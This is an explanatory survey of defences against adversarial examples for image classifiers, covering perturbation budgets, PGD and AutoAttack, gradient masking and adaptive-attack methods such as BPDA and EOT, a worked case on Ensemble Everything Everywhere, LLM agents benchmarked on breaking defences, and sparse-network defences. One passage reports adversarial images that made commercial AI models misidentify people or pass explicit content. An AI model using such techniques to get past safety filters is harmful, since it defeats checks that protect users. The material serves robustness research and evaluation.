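# Defences against adversarial examples other than adversarial training and detection: how they are built, tested and compared

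## Adversarial examples and what a defence must do

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. A classifier is a trained model that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. The best-known cases are images. For example, a photograph of a panda with a faint pattern added still looks like a panda to a person, but the classifier labels it a gibbon. Researchers described the effect in deep neural networks in 2013 and have looked for classifiers that resist it ever since. Adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from adversarial examples made during its training, has the longest record of surviving tests. Many other defences use different methods, such as pruning the network, comparing the input with stored examples or cleaning the image first, but they too must give the altered input its correct label.

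### How much the attacker may change

Here x is the original input (a list of numbers), y is its correct label and f is the classifier. An adversarial example is an input x + δ for which f(x + δ) ≠ y, where the perturbation δ comes from a set S of permitted changes. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made choosing S the first step in building any defence. A claim of robustness is meaningless unless S is specified, because an attacker free to change anything could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog.

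In most work S contains every δ whose size is at most ε (epsilon), the perturbation budget. Size can be measured with different norms. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number in the input, so the attacker can change every value in an image, but each by at most ε. The l2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can make a few large changes or many small ones. The l0 norm is the number of entries that change, which for images usually means pixels, and the attacker can give each of those pixels any colour.

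Papers in this field often use a budget of ε = 8/255 in the l-infinity norm on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as "horse" and "ship". Image files usually store each pixel's red, green and blue values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets an attacker raise or lower each value by at most 8 steps, about 3% of the range, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128.

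A change of 8 steps out of 255 is hard to see in one pixel, but a CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels square and holds 3,072 colour values, and the attacker can change them all at once. If every value moves the full 8 steps, the l2 length of the change is about 1.74. The usual l2 budget on the same images is 0.5, which would move each value by just over two steps if spread evenly. Robustness figures for different norms are therefore not comparable, even for the same data and network.

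### Why small changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a simple explanation of why such small changes matter, and it doesn't require a neural network. Suppose a linear classifier has 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. It multiplies each input by its weight, adds the products, and chooses one label if the total is positive and the other if it is negative. Suppose also that the attacker may change each input by 0.03.

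An attacker who knows the weights and wants a higher score raises every input with a positive weight and lowers every input with a negative one. Each change then increases the score by 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.0003, and a thousand of them increase it by 0.3. If the same changes have random signs instead, most of their effects cancel, and the typical shift is 0.0003 × √1,000, or about 0.01. The deliberate changes therefore move the score about thirty times as far as random noise of the same size.

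In general, the l-infinity perturbation that shifts the score most is ε · sign(w), or its negative, where w is the list of weights. It shifts the score by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. This shift grows in proportion to the number of entries in the input, even though no entry changes by more than ε. The label flips once ε exceeds |w·x| / ‖w‖₁, so this ratio is the linear classifier's exact robustness at x. In the example ‖w‖₁ is 10, so an input with a score of 0.2 keeps its label as long as each entry changes by less than 0.02. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) builds its adversarial example with twice the threshold change, which turns the score into its exact negative.

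Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on handwritten digits. A linear model had an error rate of 1.6% when telling 3s from 7s, which rose to 99% once the attacker could change each pixel by a quarter of its range. They also tested whether training neural networks on digits with random noise of that size would prepare them for the attack. It did not, and the networks still mislabelled 86% to 90% of the adversarial digits, compared with 89% for a network trained without noise.

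### How the attacker searches

A deep network is not linear, but over short distances it often behaves as if it were, and the gradient takes over the role of the weights. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly a network with weights θ does on input x with label y. Its gradient with respect to x gives, for every colour value, the direction in which a small change makes the loss worse. One step of size ε along the signs of the gradient is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues. Because the gradient changes as the input moves, the standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many smaller steps and computes the gradient afresh at each:

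xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and Π projects the result back into the budget. For an l-infinity budget, Π replaces any value that differs from the original by more than ε with the nearest permitted value. The search usually starts from a random point within the budget.

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who relies only on gradients will not do much better than PGD. This assumes that the gradients are informative. Some defences make them uninformative without removing the adversarial examples, so PGD fails even though the classifier is no safer. This is known as gradient masking.

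PGD in this form is a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the model's design, its weights and its defence. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, or has only a substitute model on which to prepare the perturbation. A black-box attack can still succeed. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, ran plain PGD against public CLIP models, which match images with text. They then gave the altered images to commercial models in service at the time, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, without access to those models' weights. In hundreds of attempts to make the models misidentify a person or let explicit images through, the success rate ranged from 22% to 100% across six models. Keeping a model secret is therefore not enough to protect it, and a serious test of a defence assumes a white-box attacker.

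### What the tests measure

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after the strongest attack tried within the budget. A better attack can only lower this number, so a published robust accuracy is an upper limit on the real one.

To make results comparable, most researchers run AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Two are self-tuning versions of PGD, one searches for the closest point with a different label, and one uses no gradients. The RobustBench leaderboard ranks models by their AutoAttack results. AutoAttack is a minimum test, and researchers must also test a new defence against an adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of how it works.

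An ordinary network has no defence against adversarial examples. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) attacked a ResNet-18, a small and widely used image network, with the PGD-based part of AutoAttack. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94% on clean images, but under attack it fell to 49% at a budget of 1/255, 5% at 2/255, and zero at 4/255, which is half the usual budget.

### Adversarial training as the yardstick

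Adversarial training builds the attack into the learning. For each batch of training images, PGD finds perturbations that raise the loss, and the training step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images, under their original labels. In symbols, training seeks the weights θ that minimise the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where the maximum runs over all δ in S. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum the defender's. Mądry and colleagues reached 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 this way in 2017. The figure now stands at about 75%:

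| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy at 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 84.59 | 49.12 |
| WideResNet-94-16, adversarial training | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| The same WideResNet with a sparsifying step added | 93.63 | 75.28 |
| Vision transformer ViT-L/2, adversarial training | 95.76 | 74.97 |

The WideResNet, a large convolutional network, comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Amini and colleagues, who also trained the ResNet-18, added an operation to it that blocks small variations in its internal signals. The modified network ranks first among the 98 CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected from RobustBench for this budget. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that the added operation masks gradients, but they tried their adaptive attack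 only on the small ResNet-18, where it lowered accuracy by a fraction of a point. The transformer, from Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, reaches 74.97% with adversarial training alone, so its result is a safer baseline for comparing other defences.

Network size affects accuracy under attack as much as the method does. On a ResNet-18, a recent low-compute variant of adversarial training, in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), reaches only 50.45% under AutoAttack. A different kind of defence that reached 60% on a ResNet-18 would be a real advance, even though the record is 15 points higher.

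At least one rival defence has a reported score above the record. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% for a randomised network trained without adversarial examples, tested with a version of AutoAttack for randomised models that averages the gradient over 20 random draws. Whether this score is comparable with the record depends on how well the averaging recovers a useful gradient.

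### What adversarial training costs

The most obvious drawback of adversarial training is the computation it requires. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that with ten PGD steps per batch, a training step takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Their best model trained on 300 million distinct synthetic images and needed more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, even though the benchmark contains only thumbnail photographs. They also fitted curves relating robustness to model size, data and computing power. The curves level off near 90%, and matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors.

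Part of the missing 10% is due to the benchmark. Three of the researchers classified the 2,629 altered test images that the model got wrong. Assuming they would have classified the remaining images correctly, their average accuracy was 90.46%, because the attack had changed what many of the 2,629 images showed. The study was small and the researchers tested themselves, but it suggests that 100% accuracy is the wrong target at 8/255.

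Robust networks also make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of RobustBench models with that of ordinarily trained networks of the same or a closely related design. The average drop in accuracy was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, and 8.5 points on ImageNet at 4/255. The drop is smaller for the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models, which average 93.65% clean accuracy, about six points below the best ordinary classifier of any design.

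Adversarial training may not protect a network against attacks that the training did not include. The accuracy of Amini and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-18 falls from 49% to 12% when the l-infinity budget doubles to 16/255. The network keeps 60% accuracy against an l2 budget of about 0.5, so some of the protection carries over, but almost none carries over to attacks that change a few pixels. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), five CIFAR-10 networks trained for l-infinity robustness kept between 3.1% and 8.5% accuracy when the attacker could change 20 of the 1,024 pixels to any colour. A network trained against pixel attacks kept 58% in the same test. Adversarial training evidently works for the kinds of change included in training, and a defender who cannot foresee the attacker's choice of norm has reason to look at other methods.

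### Correct labels instead of alarms

One alternative is a detector, which runs before or alongside the classifier and flags inputs that look adversarial. The system then refuses them or hands them to a person. This may be enough for an online service that screens uploaded pictures. It is less useful for a car in front of an altered road sign, because the car still has to identify the sign.

The two approaches also need different scores. Detectors are scored on how many adversarial inputs they catch and how many harmless ones they stop by mistake. Robust accuracy counts a refusal as an error because the system did not give the input's correct label. Some defences use the same kind of evidence as a detector, such as a disagreement between two predictions, and then repair the label. For these defences, robust accuracy depends only on the repaired label.

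### What each family takes to be the fault

Adversarial training doesn't require a theory of why networks are vulnerable, but most other defences assume one, and the theories conflict. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) reviews several: adversarial examples lie in rare pockets of the input space that training data hardly ever reach, networks behave linearly in high dimensions, or networks rely on features that predict the label well but that a tiny change to the input can alter enough to mislead them.

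- Sparse networks and sparse representations target accumulation, on the view that too many small weights and signals each pass on a little of the perturbation, as in the linear example.
- Behind nearest-neighbour classifiers lies the belief that a network's boundaries run too close to the training data, and that comparison with stored, labelled examples would move them away.
- Bayesian neural networks are a response to overconfidence: a single set of weights gives a firm answer even where the data leave the matter open, while an average over many plausible sets should not.
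- Consistency methods treat the false label as fragile, so that a second look at the input, after a small transformation or through a different task, can expose the error and perhaps correct it.
- With ensembles, output codes and extra classes, the suspect is either the accidental quirks of one model or an output layer that makes a wrong class too easy to reach.
- Generative defences assume that the perturbation carries an image away from the natural images the classifier can handle, and use a model of natural images to bring it back or to classify it directly.
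- Designers of defences with proofs start from the fact that ordinary training puts no limit on how fast the output can change, and they impose one, which yields a certified radius within which the label provably stays the same.

Some of these suppositions had evidence against them from the start. Goodfellow and colleagues reported in 2014 that averaging several models did not significantly reduce vulnerability. They also reported that networks with different designs and training data often mislabel the same adversarial example, a pattern that accidental quirks of single models would not produce.

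## How to test a defence against an attacker who knows it

An attack on a defence can fail because the classifier labels every permitted input correctly, or because adversarial examples exist and the attack was too weak to find them. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give a checklist for telling these cases apart, and ask people who have built a defence to try as hard as they can to break it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) show how to do this by attacking thirteen published defences and describing their reasoning in each case, from the first reading of the paper to the attack that worked.

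### The threat model and the target

A test starts from a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. For an image classifier, the attacker might succeed by causing any wrong label, know everything except the random numbers used at test time, and be able to change each colour value by up to 8/255. The tester has to keep to the threat model the designers chose. If they claim robustness only to l2 changes, an l-infinity attack may show that the defence has little practical use, but it does not refute the claim.

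Carlini and colleagues allow a defence to keep a secret from a white-box attacker if the defender can easily replace the secret and the attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet both conditions. A fixed random vector added to the network's output fails the second condition, because an attacker can recover the vector by comparing the actual output with the expected one.

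The attack should cover the whole pipeline, from the raw input to the final label, including any resizing, denoising or voting. If the tester leaves out a denoising step, the search optimises the perturbation for a different classifier from the one in use. Tramèr and colleagues nevertheless used simpler attacks than those in the original defence papers, staying as close as possible to plain gradient descent and adding complications only when it failed.

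Complex defences often depend on one or two components, and finding these makes the attack easier. The tester can look for them by removing components one at a time and attacking what is left. If robust accuracy falls sharply without one component, the attack should concentrate on that component. This approach helped against several of the thirteen defences, including one that represents each class by an error-correcting code. Attacking the same network with no defence is also worthwhile, since an attack that fails there probably has a bug.

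### A loss that tracks success

The tester has to choose which loss PGD will increase. The usual choice is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. This loss has two weaknesses.

An attack can increase the cross-entropy without getting closer to success. Suppose a network gives three classes the probabilities 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, and the first class is correct. The label is right and the loss is 0.92. At another point the probabilities are 0.45, 0.55 and 0, so the label is wrong, but the loss is only 0.80. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would choose the first point and miss the adversarial example, even if its search were perfect. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack, and found that many evaluations used inconsistent losses. A consistent alternative is the margin, the highest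 score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct one, which is positive exactly when the label is wrong.

Cross-entropy can also lose its gradient. If z₁, z₂ and so on are the network's scores for the classes (its logits), p₁, p₂ and so on the matching probabilities, and y the correct class, the gradient is

∇ₓ CE = −(1 − p_y) ∇ₓ z_y + Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ ∇ₓ zᵢ

When the network is almost certain, p_y is close to 1 and the other probabilities are close to 0, so every term in the gradient is nearly zero. The computer may then round the gradient to exactly zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 has this effect on almost any network without changing any predicted label. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found a published CIFAR-10 defence with this problem.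 PGD became far more effective against it once they divided the logits by a constant.

Their remedy, which is now part of AutoAttack, is the difference of logits ratio:

DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. If the correct class scores 10 and the next two score 8 and 5, the loss is −2/5, or −0.4. Multiplying all three scores by 1,000 leaves the loss at −0.4, so scaling up the logits can no longer make the gradient vanish.

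### Steps with no useful gradient

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) called gradient masking that results from a defence's design "obfuscated gradients". They traced it to operations that cannot be differentiated, randomness, and very long computations in which the gradient vanishes or explodes.

Take a defence that cleans the image with a function g before passing it to a classifier f. If g rounds each colour value to one of a few levels, its derivative is zero almost everywhere, and PGD finds no way to improve. But a cleaning step is supposed to leave the image nearly unchanged, so g(x) ≈ x, and the attacker can pretend that its derivative is 1:

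∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x = x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at x = g(x̂)

In the simplest form of backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), the attacker cleans the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image and applies the resulting step to the original image. In the general form, the attacker runs the defence unchanged to compute its output, and replaces the layer that lacks a useful gradient with a similar smooth function only when computing the gradient. Using the replacement to compute the output as well was much less effective, and against one defence it did not work at all. Because each step is slightly inaccurate, BPDA usually needs more steps than ordinary PGD.

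If no smooth replacement is available, the attacker can estimate the slope from the outputs at many nearby points. The attacker can use this method against k-winners-take-all, an activation function that makes a network's output jump when its input changes slightly.

Randomness needs a different treatment. If a defence adds fresh noise to each input, the gradient for one noise draw shows how to fool the network under that draw, and the next draw may undo the attack. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over n draws r₁, …, rₙ:

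∇ₓ E[f_r(x)] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓ f_{rᵢ}(x)

Halving the random error in this average takes four times as many draws, so the 20 draws in AutoAttack's version for randomised models may be too few for a very noisy defence. Carlini and colleagues suggest fixing the randomness to a single value and attacking again. If the attack still fails, something other than randomness is blocking it.

Some defences perform very long computations because they run an optimisation loop on the input, for example to find the closest image that a generative model can produce. Athalye and colleagues avoid differentiating the loop by writing the input as x = h(z), where h is a differentiable function whose outputs the loop leaves unchanged. The attacker then searches over z. For some defences that clean images with diffusion models, computing an exact gradient can take more memory than the attacker has.

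### More effort and other kinds of attack

Once the gradient is usable, the tester has to check that the search has run long enough. Doubling the number of steps should not produce more adversarial examples. Restarting from several random points makes the search less likely to fail because of a poor starting point, and targeting each wrong class in turn often works better than accepting any error.

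AutoAttack automates many of these choices. Its versions of PGD begin with a step of twice the budget. At set checkpoints they halve the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent moves raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, and then continue from the best point so far. Croce and Hein compared these settings on 43 models built to resist l-infinity attacks, and the choice of loss evidently mattered more than the step size. With cross-entropy, the best fixed-step version of PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.8%, and self-tuning steps lowered this only to 54.0%. Self-tuning steps with the DLR loss lowered it to 48.5%.

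The next attacks should not rely on the defence's gradients. A gradient-free attack changes the image, checks the output and keeps the changes that help. Square Attack, the one used in AutoAttack, makes up to 5,000 queries per image. Some gradient-free attacks need only the final label. A transfer attack should use a substitute model as similar as possible to the defended one. Gradient-free and transfer attacks are usually weaker than a good white-box attack, so they are mainly useful for showing that a white-box attack was poor. Randomised defences can defeat gradient-free attacks too, because the noise hides the effect of a small change.

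The tester should then combine the results image by image, and count an image as robust only if every attack on it failed. If one attack succeeds on half of the test images and a second attack succeeds on the other half, reporting either attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 50%, while the true figure is zero.

Finally, the tester should save the altered images and check them with a separate script. The script confirms that each image differs from its original by no more than the budget and that every colour value is valid, then runs the complete defence on the image again. This catches errors in the attack code that inflate the attack's measured success.

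### Signs of gradient masking

Some results are impossible, or at least very unlikely, if the attack is working properly. Athalye and colleagues and Carlini and colleagues list several that point to gradient masking:

- Accuracy stays well above zero at huge budgets. With an l-infinity budget of 128/255, an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square, so accuracy on CIFAR-10 cannot exceed 10%. A higher figure means that the attack is failing.
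- Accuracy hardly falls as the budget grows, although a larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows.
- A single large step works better than many small ones, which suggests that the longer search is getting stuck.
- Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks, even though a white-box attacker can do everything that a black-box attacker can.
- Random guessing, with perhaps 100,000 tries per image, finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.

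A plot of the loss around a test image can reveal the same problem. If the surface is full of spikes, the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the loss a short step away. A weak defence may still show none of these signs and pass every check. Carlini and colleagues warn that their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good evaluation.

A more direct check is to plant adversarial examples and see whether the attack finds them. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, designed such a test, modelled on the unit tests that programmers use to check a piece of code. It keeps the whole defended network except the last layer and works on one test image at a time:

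1. Draw random points well inside the budget around the image, and others exactly at its edge.
2. Run all of them through the network and record the signals that reach the last layer.
3. Train a new last layer with only two classes, so that it puts the image and the inner points in one class and the edge points in the other. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the original attack on the modified network.

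Every edge point is now an adversarial example, because it lies within the budget and has a different label from the image. An attack that finds none of these points is too weak to support a claim of robustness. The tester also runs a random search with about as many tries as the attack, to check that the planted examples are not too easy to find.

The original evaluations of eleven of thirteen published defences failed this test. Other researchers had already broken nine of the eleven, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the remaining two with stronger attacks. A failure shows that the evaluation provides no evidence of a defence's strength, but does not prove that the defence is weak. The test is harder to adapt to classifiers without an ordinary last layer, such as those that compare likelihoods under generative models.

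### A worked case: Ensemble Everything Everywhere

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, August 2024) reported a robust accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 without adversarial training. The best adversarially trained model in its comparison had 73.71%. Light adversarial training raised the paper's figure to 78%, which would still be a record.

The defence has three parts. It first makes four copies of the image, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels square, and enlarges them all to the same size. It then adds random noise to each copy, shifts it slightly at random, and slightly changes its contrast and colour. The network receives the copies together, as one input with twelve colour channels instead of three. The human eye inspired this design, as it makes constant small movements and sees most of a scene at low resolution.

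The layer ensemble builds on an experiment with a ResNet-152, a deeper relative of the ResNet-18. Fort and Lakshminarayanan attached a simple linear classifier to every layer and attacked the network's final output. The attack changed the predictions from the last few layers but hardly affected those from earlier layers. When the network misclassified a dog as a car, the classifiers on the middle layers still predicted a dog. The defence therefore takes a vote across the predictions from all the layers.

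The third part, CrossMax, combines the predictors' scores. An ordinary average would let an attacker get the wrong class chosen by pushing one layer's score for it very high. CrossMax first subtracts each predictor's highest score from all of that predictor's scores. Then, for each class, it subtracts the highest of the resulting scores from every predictor's score for that class. Finally, it takes the median score for each class, or the third-highest when the predictors are layers of one network, and chooses the class with the highest result.

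Suppose that three networks score an image for "dog" and "car". The first gives dog 4 and car 1, the second gives dog 3 and car 1, and the attacker has pushed the third to 0 for dog and 20 for car. The averages are 2.3 for dog and 7.3 for car, so car wins. The first subtraction takes each network's highest score away from both of its scores, which leaves 0, 0 and −20 for dog and −3, −2 and 0 for car. The second subtracts the highest score in each class, which changes nothing because both are already 0. The medians are 0 for dog and −2 for car, so dog wins.

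The same rule makes the gradient hard to use. The final score for a class depends mainly on whichever predictor ranks in the middle or third. As the attacker raises that predictor's score, another takes its place and the gradient changes abruptly. Fort and Lakshminarayanan saw this as an advantage, because the predictor the attacker has to target keeps changing. The random noise makes the gradient even less reliable.

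To check for gradient masking, they used AutoAttack's version for randomised models and tried the defence with parts of CrossMax removed, and concluded that masking was very unlikely. They also noted that attacks on their model produced recognisable features of the target class instead of noise, which suggested that the gradients carried real information. Their results for a ResNet-18 version of the defence might have raised doubts, because accuracy was 44.5% at the end of AutoAttack's run but 64.1% in the headline figure, which came from feeding the attacked images through the network again. A likely reason for the gap is that many perturbations worked only for particular draws of the noise, in which case the attack needed to average over more draws.

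Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues tested the defence in November 2024 (*Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, 2024). They found a spiky loss surface and a pass rate of only 60% on the planted-example test. Their first report wrongly put the robust accuracy close to zero.

Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traces the mistake to the attack code. The attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds. The code correctly kept the image within 8/255 of each round's starting point, but each round after the first started from the previous round's output instead of the original image. The permitted change therefore grew by 8/255 every round, up to 160/255. When Fort ran the code, the largest change was 15.8/255 after two rounds and 23.6/255 after three. One of the published attack images differed from its original by 83/255, which is clearly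 visible. The testers acknowledged the error within days.

The testers corrected the attack and split the work between two scripts, one to produce the altered images and one to check them. They used 100 CIFAR-10 images and their own model, trained with the released code. AutoAttack left the model with 61.8% accuracy. As the testers strengthened the attack in stages, accuracy fell to 54.0%, then 32.6%, 27.5% and 11.3%, and the lowest figure they reached was 10.9%. With only 100 images, chance could move a result near 11% by about six points either way, but it cannot explain a fall of 50 points. The model was the same throughout, so AutoAttack had missed most of the adversarial examples. By comparison, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 keeps about 49% accuracy.

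Fort objects that the testers attacked a small demonstration version. In a preliminary measurement, a stronger version that used all 54 layers of a ResNet-152 kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under Fort's own attack. If the true figure is near 20%, it is still less than half of the 48% in the original paper. Fort also argues that some successful attacks change what an image shows. At a lecture, most of the audience gave the same labels as the model, calling an altered image of a house a road and an altered image of the sea a mountain. This test used only two images and a short list of possible answers, though Bartoldson and colleagues also found that attacks at 8/255 can change what people see. Such changes may explain some of the errors, but probably not a drop from 62% to 11%.

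The case also weakens the popular argument that a model is robust if attacks on it produce recognisable shapes. Attacks on this model produced such shapes, but its gradients still caused AutoAttack to miss most of the adversarial examples. A defence therefore still needs to be tested with an adaptive attack, even if the attack images are recognisable.

### How often published defences have failed

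Athalye and colleagues examined all nine defences at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the other two used adversarial training. Attacks defeated six of the seven completely, reducing their accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and defeated the seventh partly, reducing its accuracy to 55% on handwritten digits. Because the sample included almost all the defences at the conference, selection cannot explain the result.

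The criticism led researchers to test new defences with adaptive attacks, which were rare in 2017 and nearly universal by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues nevertheless broke all thirteen of the defences they chose from three leading conferences, and most proved no more robust than a baseline model. They chose defences that illustrated different ideas, so their result does not estimate how many defences across the field would fail. But they reported every defence they selected and needed no new techniques. In many cases the designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Some had combined their defence with adversarial training and got less robustness than adversarial training gives alone, because a weak attack during training produces weak examples to learn from.

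A standard attack can expose many exaggerated claims of robustness. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers and found lower robust accuracy than the papers reported in all but two cases, with a gap of more than ten percentage points for 13 models. AutoAttack is only a minimum test, though, as the Ensemble Everything Everywhere case shows.

These failures have continued. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, describes a bug in the evaluation code of a defence published at a leading security conference. Changing one line of the code reduced the defence's accuracy to 0%. The defence paper's own figures already showed signs of a faulty test.

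### Can AI agents do the testing?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy worked against all thirteen defences. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) tested this claim with agents built on large language models. Each agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must write an attack that stays within the budget. The defence counts as broken if its robust accuracy falls below half of its clean accuracy.

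The benchmark contains 51 implementations of defences from research papers and 24 from a self-study course, where the code is short and tidy. The conference version gives these success rates:

| Attacker | Research code broken (%) | Course exercises broken (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of agents | 37 | 87 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30 | 79 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 13 | 75 |

The difference between the columns suggests that understanding the attack is not the main obstacle. In an earlier preprint of the paper, the best agent, based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, got 31 of 51 research implementations to run in the required form and made 22 of them differentiable. It produced a working one-step attack on 13 and a successful PGD attack on 11. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written in an obsolete version of the TensorFlow library, mostly because the agents kept calling functions that version lacks. Human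 testers have similar trouble. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long reimplementing the 2018 defences as attacking them.

Some of the 37% may come from memorisation, since the models' training data probably included published attacks on several of these defences. But giving an agent the relevant attack paper hardly improved its results, so memorisation is unlikely to explain much. The benchmark also uses simplified versions of some defences, and breaking a simplified version does not prove that the original is weak.

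The results only partly contradict the 2020 claim. A fixed program still cannot replace an adaptive attack, as AutoAttack's 61.8% shows. But an agent that reads the code and revises its attack does the tailoring that Tramèr and colleagues thought needed a person. With models from 2025, such agents succeeded on more than a third of real implementations. In *Claudini* (2026), agents also devised white-box attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing ones, though they did much worse without a library of earlier attacks to build on.

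Someone building a defence can now cheaply test it with an agent as well as AutoAttack. In the preprint, an attempt on one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74. A successful attack that passes the separate check of the saved images is conclusive evidence against the defence, even if an agent wrote it, but a failure may mean only that the agent could not get the code to run.

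## Sparse networks and sparse representations

In a sparse classifier, most of the numbers in some part of the computation are zero. Pruning permanently sets most of a network's weights to zero. Sparse activation methods, such as k-winners-take-all and stochastic activation pruning, keep the weights but let only some of the units in a layer stay active for each input. Sparse front ends rewrite the image as a sum of simple patterns and keep only the few with the largest coefficients. All of these designs are meant to reduce the number of tiny changes an attacker can combine into a large effect on the output.

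### The case for sparsity in a linear classifier

In the earlier example of a linear classifier with 1,000 weights of ±0.01, an attacker with a budget of ε = 0.03 shifts the score by ε‖w‖₁ = 0.03 × 10 = 0.3. In *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends*, Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues (2018) calculated how much a front end reduces this shift.

Any image of N values can be written as a sum of N fixed patterns ψ₁, …, ψ_N, each multiplied by a coefficient. The patterns all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. If they are well chosen, a few coefficients capture nearly all of a natural image. Wavelets, which are small local patches of light and dark, are often used. The front end computes the coefficients, keeps the K largest, sets the others to zero and rebuilds the image.

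Suppose that a perturbation e does not change which K coefficients are largest. If the image consists only of those K patterns, the front end leaves it intact and removes every part of e that lies outside them. If P is the operation that keeps only the part along the K patterns, the score shifts by

w · Pe = e · Pw

so the largest possible shift is ε‖Pw‖₁ instead of ε‖w‖₁.

To compare the two, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues treat the weights as independent random numbers with mean and median zero and average size μ. Without the front end, the shift is about εμN. An attacker who knows the weights but not the front end still uses the perturbation ε · sign(w). Each of the K patterns then contributes εμ on average, so the total shift is about εμK, or K/N of what it was without the front end. If the front end keeps 20 of 1,000 coefficients, the shift falls from 0.3 to 0.006.

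An attacker who also knows the front end uses ε · sign(Pw), which works better by an amount that depends on the patterns. The shift is about 0.009 if each pattern covers only four inputs and none overlap, but about 0.034, nearly six times the K/N figure, if each is a wave across all 1,000 inputs. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues therefore assume localised patterns in their proof for this attacker, and their bound is looser than K/N by a factor that grows with powers of log N.

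Localised patterns also make it harder for the attacker to change which coefficients survive. The selection cannot change if the smallest surviving coefficient exceeds 2ε times the largest l1 norm among the patterns. In the example, this threshold is 0.12 for the four-input patterns and about 1.9 for the waves.

A smaller shift is useful only if the clean score does not shrink as much. Removing weights can lower both parts of the robustness ratio |w·x| / ‖w‖₁, which is 0.02 for an input with a score of 0.2. Removing 500 of the 1,000 weights halves ‖w‖₁ to 5, and the effect on robustness depends on how much those weights contributed to the score:

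| Share of the score lost | Remaining score | Largest change withstood |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Half | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Three quarters | 0.05 | 0.01 |

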